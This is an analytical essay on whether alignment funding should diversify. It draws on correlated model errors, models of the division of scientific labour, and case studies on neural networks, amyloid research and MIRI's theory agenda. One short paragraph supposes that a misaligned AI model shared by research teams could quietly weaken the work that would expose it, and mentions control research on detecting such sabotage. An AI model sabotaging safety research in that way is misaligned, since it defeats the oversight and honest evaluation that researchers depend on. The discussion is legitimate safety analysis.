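A thousand AI systems doing research would be much less useful than their number suggests if they all had the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much the mistakes of different language models overlap. The overlap grew as models became more capable, and models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Arb Research lists the paper as a criticism of having AI systems supervise one another. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, particularly when both models are very capable.

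Ideas, like errors, can overlap. The best direct comparison of language models with people comes from social science. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, gave the same tasks to 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. They had to predict which features of an academic paper are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and propose theories to explain the pattern. The study scored their answers against a statistical analysis of a large set of papers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the result expected from random guessing.

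| Task | Average AI | Average human | AI predictions pooled | Human predictions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Gender, single features | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The average model did at least as well as the average person on three tasks. On a fourth, pairs of features for gender, both groups scored close to chance. But pooling raised the human score by 0.15 to 0.22, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for the AI score. On single features, the pooled human score was still higher when the groups were the same size, so the advantage did not come from having more humans than models. Only the difference for race was statistically significant.

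Similarly, people's theories were more varied than the models', which were more elaborate. Independent raters who did not know the source preferred the models' theories, but the extra complexity did not make predictions more accurate. A grantmaker who reads hundreds of proposals could easily make the same mistake.

The models were, however, more likely than people to revise a theory when the evidence went against it. If AI models doing research share an error, they might abandon it faster than human researchers would, provided that some experiment reveals it. The study tested predictions of correlations in one area of social science, so it can only suggest what would happen in alignment research.

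A standard formula shows how much the overlap could matter. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. With 25 reviewers and a correlation of 0.1, this is 7.4. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.9, and no number of extra reviewers could bring it above 2. Running the same model a thousand times is cheap, but if the runs share most of their errors, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few.

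### How shared models could correlate separately funded work

This kind of correlation is easy to miss because it does not show up in anyone's budget. Suppose three foundations with different views each fund a team, one working on interpretability, one on control and one on theory. This portfolio is diverse by the usual measures, but the teams' work could still be correlated if they all use the same AI model to search the literature, suggest what to try next, write the analysis code and look for mistakes in the results.

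If three teams use the same model, it could make their work more similar at each stage. If it tends to overlook certain older papers, all three teams will miss them. If it rates an idea as unpromising, teams that might have disagreed about the idea may all drop it before discussing it. A subtle error in its statistical code can appear in three sets of results, which then seem to confirm one another. When the teams ask it to check their work, it is likely to miss the same type of error that it made.

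Funders could correlate research bets further by screening proposals with the same model their grantees use, which is tempting because grant investigators are scarce. The model might then favour proposals that it had helped to write, or would have written, over unusual ones. Concentration, measured as the sum of squared shares, is 0.10 for ten equal funders, but 0.50 for models if half the grantees rely on one model and half on another.

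In the worst case, the model is itself misaligned and could quietly weaken the research that would have exposed it, in every team that used it. Honest teams with different methods and funders might then all conclude that the model was safe. Control researchers work on detecting this kind of sabotage, but their experiments also increasingly rely on AI.

Not all shared tools are dangerous in this way. Scientists have long used the same statistical software and read the same journals. If a model writes code that has to pass thorough tests, the tests will often expose a shared weakness. The risk is greatest when the model chooses a question or judges an answer and nobody has an independent way to check.

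Singer and Garzino Demo think that AI could make research more varied instead. They argue that the advantages of a diverse group come from the structure of difficult problems rather than from anything specifically human, so a team of AI agents with different approaches should have them too. Such a team could explore many unpopular ideas at a lower cost than any human field could. Their case is theoretical, and it requires agents that differ in more than their instructions. Goel and colleagues' findings suggest that choosing models from different companies may not be enough.

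Funders could measure the problem by planting known errors in a set of alignment papers, asking several models and several people to review them, and counting how often any two reviewers miss the same error. If models from different companies miss the same errors as each other much more often than they miss the same errors as people, a grant that pays for one careful human reviewer may be worth more than a hundred additional automated reviews.

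## What models of divided scientific labour show

Moving some effort to agendas that don't rely on an assumption the others share is supposed to raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The probability model used earlier supports this, but it treats each agenda's chance of success as fixed. That chance also depends on how many people work on the agenda, and people choose where to work partly by watching each other. Philosophers and economists have modelled these choices since the 1980s. Their models give good reason to think a field should divide its effort, but weaker reason to think it will do so on its own.

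### Why some people should work on the weaker method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives a researcher better odds, so everyone uses it, and they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but someone who could assign chemists to methods would have had some of them build models.

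The reason is diminishing returns. Suppose 100 researchers choose between methods A and B, of which at most one can succeed. With n people, A has a 0.6n/(n + 10) chance of success and B has a 0.2n/(n + 10) chance. However many people join, the chance stays below 60% for A and 20% for B, and ten people are enough to reach half of either limit.

| People on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Either succeeds |
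|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| 90 and 10 | 54% | 10% | 64% |
| 80 and 20 | 53% | 13% | 67% |
| 66 and 34 | 52% | 15% | 68% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 17% | 67% |

The hundredth person on A adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on B adds 1.8. The best split is about 66 people on A and 34 on B, but a funder doesn't need to find it exactly. Putting ten people on B achieves nearly three quarters of the possible gain over leaving B empty, and an even split is almost as good as the best one.

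This division of labour doesn't require researchers to disagree about the evidence. All 100 can think that A is more promising while 34 of them work on B. Kitcher points out that choosing B then makes sense only for someone who cares whether the community succeeds, since a researcher working alone should pick A.

His paper also contains a case for concentrating. Suppose that one of two rival theories is true, and that the favourite is true with probability q. If everyone works on the favourite, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount u₂, but only if the true theory overcomes its current problems, which has probability p. Dividing is then better if

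p × u₂ > (2q − 1) × u₁.

If p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, dividing is better when the favourite theory is 60% likely to be true (0.25 against 0.2) and worse when it is 70% likely (0.25 against 0.4). So a modest lead can justify putting everyone on one theory if a united early start is worth much more than a later resolution.

### Credit for being first

Researchers who choose for themselves may not reach the best split, even if they know what it is. Kitcher supposes that they want a prize for solving the problem, and that everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win it. With 66 people on A and 34 on B, each person on A has a 0.79% chance of the prize and each person on B has a 0.45% chance, so people on B would move to A.

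But the same ambition keeps researchers from all working on A. If all 100 did, each would have a 0.55% chance of success, while the first to switch to B would have a 1.8% chance. Researchers keep switching until 80 work on A and 20 on B, when each has a 0.67% chance. The community then succeeds 67% of the time, which is almost as often as possible and much more often than a community of selfless researchers who each choose the best method.

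Under science's priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this rule distributes researchers among research programmes especially efficiently.

Credit is a much weaker incentive to work on long shots. If B's upper limit were 5% instead of 20%, the community should still put about 17 people on it. But the first person to move from A to B would cut their chance of the prize from 0.55% to 0.45%, so nobody would move. Many neglected approaches in alignment are long shots like this, even according to people who want someone to try them.

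Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume that researchers know each method's odds of success and what their colleagues are doing. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised the models for depending on such assumptions, as Weisberg's project summary *Division of Cognitive Labor* explains. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, which weakens the claim that it divides labour efficiently. If published results are unreliable, researchers may choose the wrong methods.

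### Methods that need a critical mass

Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. Suppose that A and B reach their full 60% and 20% chances of success with 20 people each, and that with n people, where n is less than 20, a method has (3n² − n³/10)/400 of its full chance. If everyone works on A, a person who switched to B alone would have a 0.15% chance of winning the prize instead of 0.6%, so everyone stays on A.

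If six people leave together, however, each has a 0.72% chance. Others then do better by following them, until 25 people work on B and the community's chance of success has risen from 60% to 80%. Kitcher therefore thought it could help if laboratory directors had the power to move their whole group to a new method.

If theoretical work on alignment needs a critical mass, one large grant like Resolution's may achieve more than the same money divided among isolated researchers. Theory agendas average fewer than ten people each, so some could easily be too small to reveal their potential.

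### Why competitors choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin reached a less favourable conclusion about prizes. They noted that scientists often make the same discovery independently, and found that, in their model, competition makes research projects too similar.

Suppose two teams compete for a prize that goes to the first to succeed. Both use the same approach, which has a 30% chance of success, and they always succeed or fail together. If both succeed, each is equally likely to be first, so each has a 15% chance of the prize. One team could switch to an unrelated approach with a 15% chance of success. The chance that at least one team succeeds would rise from 30% to 40.5%, but the switching team's chance of the prize would fall to about 13%. The other team's chance would rise to about 28%, because its rival would no longer succeed every time it did. A team that wants the prize would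 therefore keep the shared approach, even though switching would help its competitor and society.

This is consistent with the finding that credit spreads researchers out. In the 100-researcher example, competition for a prize puts 20 people on B, which is better than everyone choosing the favourite but still short of the best number, 34.

Dasgupta and Maskin's result depends on unusual projects costing more. If they didn't, both the team and society would want the team's project to differ from other teams' projects. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise found that neither firms nor society preferred correlation for its own sake. In alignment, the equivalent of the extra cost is that unusual projects are harder to fund and lead to fewer jobs.

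The number of employers matters too. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) found that a merger between competing firms reduces both the variety of projects and the amount of duplication, while more intense competition increases variety. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* identifies conditions under which larger hierarchies invest in fewer projects, but also cases in which firms diversify too much to block rivals. These models are about companies that compete for profits, but they give some reason to expect that a few large labs would explore less than many small ones, while also duplicating less work.

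### How a field can drop the better option too early

In the models so far, researchers know the odds. Zollman (2007) studied a community that has to discover them, using a model that two economists had proposed. It works as follows:

1. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds slightly more or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. In fact it is better, with a success rate of 50.1%. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in B.
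2. In each round, researchers who think B is probably better try it 1,000 times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
3. Researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. The process ends when everyone is almost certain that B is better, or when everyone has switched to A. In the second case nobody is testing B any more, so nobody can discover the mistake.

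The two options are so close that B succeeds less than half the time in about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials. A batch with only 475 successes would reduce a researcher's confidence in B from 54% to 49%, enough to make them switch to A. If everyone sees everyone's results, this batch could make every researcher who was less than about 55% confident give up B at once, unless better results arrived in the same round. In a ring where each researcher sees only two neighbours' results, the batch affects only the researcher who ran it and those two neighbours, and the others keep testing.

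Zollman found that communities whose members knew less about each other's results were more likely to settle on the better option, but took longer. He later concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period in which it pursues several approaches before settling on one. Either poor communication or stubborn researchers, who start with strong opinions and need a lot of evidence to change them, can provide this. But a community with both may disagree for so long that it never settles on the better option. Diversity is useful in the model only because it produces evidence, so once the evidence is clear, researchers who keep using the worse option waste their effort.

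### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's main historical example is the cause of peptic ulcers. Some researchers had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomach lining of 1,180 people, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting them. For about three decades, research and treatment concentrated on acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers. On Zollman's account, careful scientists abandoned the bacterial hypothesis too soon because one convincing study reached too many of them.

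Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, dispute the role of Palmer's study. They searched the English-language literature of the preceding decade and found signs that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not replicate their results. Treatments that reduced acid, including surgery to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, seemed to work. Many researchers also thought ulcers had several causes, such as stress and inherited weakness, so they were not simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

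If this is right, the case is poor evidence that scientists can communicate too much, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that clear examples of that are easy to find. The field still neglected the correct explanation for decades, and the reasons are more relevant to alignment than one influential paper would be. Early versions of the neglected idea were wrong in their details, and the main approach produced treatments that helped patients without removing the cause. Training on feedback could have a similar effect if it makes current models behave well enough that few people look for whatever would make a more capable model dangerous.

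### How far the results hold

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of parameter values. With ten researchers, the advantage of poor communication fell below two percentage points when B's success rate was 51% instead of 50.1%, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger communities also gained little from poor communication. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, communities that shared everything settled on the better option 99.12% of the time and needed 20 rounds on average, while those arranged in a ring always settled on it but needed 1,977 rounds.

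Poor communication helps only when learning is hard, either because there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, or the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues add that even then, limiting communication is a strange remedy, since it deprives researchers of data when data are scarce. A community could instead demand more evidence before it drops an option, or have some members keep testing the option that looks worse. But they did find that the need for transient diversity held in all the models they discussed.

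Experiments with people give mixed results on whether limiting communication helps groups solve problems. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes one in which teams of six improved a technology in stages. Less connected teams often reached the most advanced versions, but teams whose members all saw each other's innovations did not. In another experiment, poor communication generally made groups worse at solving problems.

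Another type of model represents possible approaches as points on a landscape, where greater height means more valuable results. Researchers explore it without knowing the heights in advance. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) compared researchers who ignore others' work, "followers" who build on it, and "mavericks" who avoid approaches already tried. The mavericks discovered far more than the others, and mixing them with followers also worked well. This seemed to strongly support funding unconventional research.

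However, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors behind these conclusions and showed that deliberately seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. But Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, built another landscape model and found that combining researchers who explore with researchers who develop others' findings helps, unless researchers can move only to approaches very close to their current one. Thoma notes that Weisberg and Muldoon had studied only this restricted kind of movement. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that cognitive diversity helped only when the problem was hard enough.

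Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, used a more rugged landscape, with over a million approaches and many peaks. Researchers in one community regularly copied the best approach they could see, while those in another copied a randomly chosen approach that was better than their own. The second community was slower but ended up with better results, because its members explored several peaks before they gathered on one. The advantage was less reliable when researchers copied each other in every round, which left them no time to explore.

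Wu's result suggests that researchers leaving a disappointing agenda can move to any agenda that looks better, and don't all need to join the current favourite. But in a mixed community, those who always copied the best approach did better early on and still benefited from what the others discovered. Because exploring helps other people in this way, someone probably has to fund it.

### Measures that could keep approaches alive

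Wu and O'Connor considered which ways of maintaining diversity a real research community could use. Several that work in models, including stubbornness, biased reasoning and distrust between groups, would be harmful or impractical to promote. They recommend that funders coordinate so that some money always goes to less popular research, that researchers whose work others tend to overlook receive support, and that companies be required to share their findings.

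Wu and O'Connor describe a model in which a small group reads everyone's results but doesn't share its own. The rest of the community has less evidence, so it tests more options for longer. The secretive group learns from these tests and reaches the truth more often than the others. A frontier lab that reads public alignment research but withholds its own may therefore be better informed than anyone else, while outside researchers repeat experiments that have already failed inside the lab.

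Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science help shape a good division of labour, which does not come from an invisible hand alone. Coordination should be easier in alignment than in most fields because one funder dominates, but a misjudgement by that funder would also do more damage.

### Which conditions alignment meets

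Alignment research seems to meet the condition of diminishing returns. So many people already work on iterative alignment that another researcher probably adds little there compared with an early member of a promising small agenda. The field also resembles Zollman's model, because evidence about an approach comes mainly from the people who pursue it. Now that MIRI has left agent foundations, the field will learn much less about whether that work could have succeeded.

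The most serious difference is that alignment lacks a clear signal of success. Kitcher assumes that researchers can tell whether an answer is correct, and Zollman's researchers can count successes. In alignment, a method can pass every test on current models and fail on a more capable one. Suppose that in the 100-researcher example A can also produce a wrong answer that looks right, and that the field then adopts it because A was the favourite. If this happens in half the cases where B has the right answer, the 66–34 split succeeds 60% of the time instead of 68%. If it happens in all of them, the split succeeds only 52% of the time, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Funding alternatives is therefore worth much less without research on how to tell a real solution from one that only looks right.

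The field may also have little time to switch approaches. A round in Zollman's model has no fixed length, but if it took six months, even the 20 rounds that the well-connected community of 100 needed would take ten years. An interpretability researcher might also need years to become good at agent foundations. These delays are a problem for any plan in which the field tries several approaches and then converges on the best. They are less of a problem for Kitcher's argument, because the 34 people on B are already working on it if A fails and nobody has to change method. The labs would still have to adopt what B produced.

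Nearly all of these models also assume a fixed list of options, and alignment's list may not yet include a good one. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that developing new theories draws on the same labour as working on existing ones, so a community that assigns everyone to existing theories will never find another. Its model lets researchers start new theories, and they do so more often as the old ones become less rewarding. A funder who spreads money evenly over every known agenda could still miss the one that works if nobody has had time to think of it.

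## Fields that backed one approach, and what became of the others

The models of divided labour give different answers under different assumptions, so this section looks at what happened in real fields. People who favour unusual research often cite neural networks, which a few researchers kept studying while most computer vision researchers used other methods. Alzheimer's research is a common warning against betting too heavily on one idea. Alignment has its own example, from a period when theory was the popular bet.

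### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections, so nobody has to write rules for it. Researchers largely gave up on the approach twice. Its pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* that AI based on logical rules displaced the first simple networks in the 1960s. In the 1990s, other learning methods worked better on the modest datasets of the time, so most computer vision researchers had good evidence for using something other than neural networks.

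The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit funded mostly by governments, kept supporting the minority. Hinton joined CIFAR in 1987 and also received grants from Canada's research council (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on how brains and machines learn. Its budget was $2.5 million over five years, according to Hemmadi (2024, *‘Future leaders’*). The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 people.

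Half a million dollars a year was little even for CIFAR. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists $25 million in federal money for the whole institute from April 2007 to August 2011, or about $5.7 million a year. According to its *Learning in Machines & Brains*, CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008 and spent roughly $10 million on it in the first ten years. The full cost of sustaining the approach was higher, because universities were already paying the professors' salaries and the research council was paying for some of their work.

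*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the annual contest that changed most people's minds about neural networks. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winning program in 2011 got all five guesses wrong on 25.8% of the photographs. In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a large neural network and cut the error rate to 16.4%. The runner-up, which used older methods, got 26.2% wrong, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

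The vast majority of contest entries in 2013 used similar networks, and by 2014 almost every team did. The rest of computer vision took a little longer. The researcher Pont-Tuset counted terms such as "deep" and "neural network" in paper titles at CVPR, one of the field's main conferences. They appeared in 0.8% of titles in 2013, 3.7% in 2014, 14.5% in 2015 and 23.5% in 2016. Many papers don't name their method in the title, so the real shares were probably higher. Feigin (2015), in *Reflections on CVPR 2015*, had the impression that at least 75% of that year's papers used or discussed neural networks.

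CIFAR spent little on an unpopular approach that became hugely successful, but it is less clear what difference its money made. A Swiss group outside the programme won smaller image-recognition contests with similar networks in 2011, so CIFAR may have brought the change forward by only a few years. The method that won in 2012 also differed somewhat from the one the programme had been developing. Early summer schools concentrated on training networks one layer at a time before the main training began, and the 2012 network skipped this step. CIFAR's main contribution was probably to keep a group of skilled people together until there was enough data and computing power for their approach to work. Sutskever, for instance, attended several of the summer schools.

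The minority also depended on the majority. Mainstream computer vision researchers built the ImageNet dataset and ran the contest, and both sides accepted the score as a fair test. Without such a test, alignment researchers might take far longer to notice that a small theory group had solved an important problem.

### Alzheimer's disease and amyloid

Amyloid-beta is a protein fragment that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up sets off the disease, so preventing or removing it should help. The evidence for the hypothesis was strong, because some families carry mutations that affect amyloid and cause the disease unusually early. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, adds that amyloid was an attractive drug target and that brain scans eventually let researchers check whether a drug was removing it.

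Much of the pharmaceutical industry therefore chose the same strategy. Public money was heavily concentrated too. The journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $1.6 billion that year on projects that mentioned amyloid, about half of its Alzheimer's spending. That figure overstates the bet on amyloid, since a project can mention it while testing another explanation. But the drug companies made the same choice even though they had separate budgets and each would have profited from finding a better target. As with sparse autoencoders in interpretability, having many funders did not produce much variety.

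Critics say that the field also suppressed alternatives. In 2019, Sharon Begley of the health news site *STAT* interviewed scientists who had worked on other explanations. They said that believers in the amyloid hypothesis had influenced which papers appeared in leading journals and who received grants or tenure, and Begley blamed this for holding back progress towards a cure for decades. Scientists whose applications failed have an obvious reason to blame the reviewers. They may still be right, but the larger problem is that nobody knows what their projects would have found.

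The amyloid bet eventually produced drugs. The United States approved two antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. In lecanemab's main trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Those on the drug declined 27% less, but the difference was only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale.

Researchers still disagree about whether such effects matter to patients. A 2026 review by Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, covered 17 trials of amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review*, it concluded that the effects on thinking and dementia severity were "trivial" at 18 months, and that the drugs probably slightly increase the risk of brain swelling. But the main trials of lecanemab and donanemab had only about 3,500 participants between them, so most people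 in the review must have been in trials of other antibodies, several of which had already failed. The poor average result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit from the best two drugs.

The other news from late 2026 was just as divided:

- The World Alzheimer Report concluded that the disease is no longer untreatable, partly because new drugs modestly slow its early stages, according to Cassella (2026), in *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*.
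- Lecanemab's effect may last for five years, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports. This is weaker evidence than the original trial, because the placebo group could switch to the drug after 18 months.
- A new study questions whether reducing amyloid can make a meaningful difference to patients in the long term, according to Simons (2026), in *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer’s Drugs Are a Bust*.

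Yassine does not think the disappointing results mean that researchers should drop amyloid altogether, but he asks whether they moved too quickly from inherited Alzheimer's, where the genetic evidence is strong, to the much more common form that develops late in life. Alignment researchers who experiment on current language models take a similar step when they assume that their findings, however well supported, will apply to very different future systems.

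Companies are now funding more alternatives. BioPharma Dive's *Alzheimer's disease* collects stories about a cholesterol drug that may also work against Alzheimer's and about drugs aimed at tau, another protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen's early results from targeting tau were promising but left important questions open. If one of these drugs works much better than the antibodies, the critics will have a strong case that the field should have funded it earlier. So far, the Alzheimer's case is good evidence that a field can stay concentrated through decades of disappointing trials, but it does little to show that spreading the money would have led to a cure.

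### When theory was alignment's shared bet

In 2014, a funder concerned about correlated bets would probably have worried that alignment research was too theoretical. The field was tiny, and MIRI was one of the few organisations working on it full-time. That year, MIRI published a research agenda about idealised agents. One problem was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Another was how an agent could justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

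Work on these problems rested on the assumptions that developers would need this kind of understanding to align a very capable system and that researchers could supply it before such a system existed. The funding was small by today's standards. Coefficient Giving gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite serious doubts about its research. A year later it promised $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had been very impressed by one of MIRI's papers.

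Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, made MIRI's mathematics harder to apply without refuting any of it. Someone who trains a neural network does not choose the principles by which it reasons, so a better theory of ideal reasoning had no obvious place in the process. Deep learning also gave safety researchers something to experiment on. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed problems that machine learning researchers could start on straight away. The following year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour, an early form of the training on feedback that most of the field now works on.

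MIRI tried to adapt by publishing a second agenda in 2016, about systems built with machine learning, and by starting a new, mostly secret line of research in 2017. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that this research was not making enough progress. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication, because it expected alignment research to come too late unless governments stopped the race to build more capable systems. Its agent foundations work ended the same year.

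MIRI therefore gave up mainly on the assumption about time. It did not conclude that the problems in its 2014 agenda were unimportant, and nobody has shown that they were. The success of experimental work is equally hard to judge. Training on feedback has made current chatbots far more useful and better behaved, which few people would have predicted in 2014, but what matters most is whether it will work on systems that people can no longer supervise. Still, the argument for diversifying would have favoured experiments in 2014, so it does not always support funding more theory.

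It is also unclear how much the early field could have diversified. In 2005, alignment researchers had no AI systems that resembled the ones they were worried about, so experiments would have taught them little. They concentrated on theory partly because they had no alternative, and did so less once they had one.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

None of the three cases shows what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, come closer to an answer by studying how areas of biomedical research changed after a dominant scientist died. Such deaths change who leads an area without changing the evidence, which makes it easier to separate the effect of leadership from the effect of evidence.

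The study covers 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Azoulay and colleagues used the content of papers to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared them with 31,142 similar subfields where the eminent scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The table shows that most of this growth was in papers that other scientists later cited heavily.

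| Papers by non-collaborators, ranked by citations | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the additional authors were new to the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on more recent ideas, mostly from outside it. Their papers did not usually overturn the star's views.

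The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling funding or journals. Only three of the 452 stars had served on an NIH grant panel in the five years before their death, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, and outsiders' output did grow more after the deaths of more heavily cited stars. Funding may have mattered more after a star's death. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' output grew by 9% where the star's collaborators held a large share of the funding and by 19% where they held less, although this comparison cannot establish that funding caused the difference.

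If alignment works in the same way, a few respected researchers could narrow the field without rejecting any grant applications. New researchers may assume that such capable people have already considered the obvious alternatives, or may not want to spend years arguing with them. A funder could try to reduce this effect by publicly asking for proposals that contradict its views.

The results are much less clear about whether science as a whole gained. The outsiders did not publish more papers in total, so their new work replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows how valuable that work would have been. Total output within the subfields rose by about 5%, which could be chance. Citations measure influence, and researchers who share a mistaken assumption may heavily cite papers that share it too. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields structured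 differently from the life sciences. Alignment is much smaller and younger, and a few companies control most of its expensive equipment.

### The outsiders nobody remembers

Neural networks are a famous example of an unpopular approach because they succeeded. Suppose 100 fields each have one unpopular approach, and ten of these approaches turn out to be right. If historians write about all ten successes but only one in twenty of the failures, readers will hear about 14 or 15 unpopular approaches, and about 69% of them will be successes, although the true rate is 10%. A funder who learned from these stories would be far too optimistic about unpopular approaches.

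A failed bet can also cost more than a successful one. In 1989, the state of Utah set aside $5 million for research into cold fusion, a claimed way to release nuclear energy at room temperature that most physicists rejected. That sum was at least twice CIFAR's first commitment to neural networks. The physicists were right, and the institute Utah funded closed two years later.

Concentrated fields can also be right. Most of the leading COVID-19 vaccines were designed around the virus's spike protein. If it had been a bad target, many of them could have failed together, but it worked very well. Computer vision is another example if we count from 2012 rather than 2004. Almost every ImageNet team rushed to copy that year's winner, the kind of herding that people worry about in alignment, and the best error rate fell from 16.4% to 6.7% in two years.

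Researchers running a fair study would have to choose their cases before knowing how they ended. They could take every programme that CIFAR was running in 2004, or a random sample of fields from an old NIH budget, and list the main approach and its rivals in each. They would then record what each approach cost and judge all of them after the same number of years, keeping the fields in which nothing worked. The hardest part would be estimating what the main approach would have achieved with the money that went to its rivals. They would need that estimate to test the claim in premise 5 that diversifying raises the chance of success at an acceptable cost.

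In the earlier example of ten agendas with a shared assumption that is 60% likely to be true, an outsider needs only about a 1.2% chance of success to be as valuable as an eleventh agenda of the usual kind. So the study would mainly need to show whether outsiders succeed about one time in a hundred or one time in twenty, the rate we assumed in that example. Twenty fields would be too few, because even with a 5% success rate there is a 36% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 fields, we should expect about one success at the lower rate and five at the higher one.

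Without such a study, these cases give premise 5 only limited support. An unpopular approach clearly won in just one of them, and that approach had unusual advantages. A few professors could pursue it cheaply for decades, and when it worked, a public contest proved it to everyone within a year. Alignment research can probably be done at low cost too, but the field would still need a way to recognise success and enough time to act on it.

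## The case for funding theory and neglected approaches

If we cannot learn from history how often unusual approaches succeed, a funder has to judge the ones available now. There are four main reasons to support them: theory may apply to AI unlike today's, labs will not pay for some kinds of work, a first test of a new idea can be cheap, and AI systems have made hard proofs much easier to produce. These reasons favour different grants. A two-week experiment on a language model is cheap, but we learn little from it about other kinds of AI, while a theory that covers every kind could take years to develop.

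### Results that may outlast today's models

Most alignment findings come from experiments on particular models and could become obsolete with a new kind of system, whereas a theorem applies to any system that meets its conditions. Resolution, for instance, hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, which show that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if developers use enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to change that. It wants to bring real training close enough to the conditions of a proof for the proof to give some confidence. A new kind of system may also fail to meet those conditions, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

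The most direct objection comes from Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which argues that an approach with no sign of working now is unlikely to work later, on the assumption that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones.

A lack of early results is weaker evidence against a research agenda if a sound agenda would probably not have produced any yet. Suppose an agenda has a 5% chance of eventually working, and that 10% of agendas that will never work still show promising results on current models. If 80% of the agendas that will work show such results by now, their absence lowers the agenda's chance to 1.2%. If only 20% do, because the theory is useless until it is nearly complete, the chance falls only to 4.5%.

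In the earlier example of ten agendas, if the assumption is 60% likely to hold, an outsider needs about a 1.2% chance of success to be as worth funding as an eleventh ordinary agenda. The theory has about that chance even in the harsher case. But if the assumption is 90% likely to hold, the outsider needs nearly a 10% chance, and the theory falls far short in both cases. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how closely future AI will resemble today's, and less about the quality of the theory.

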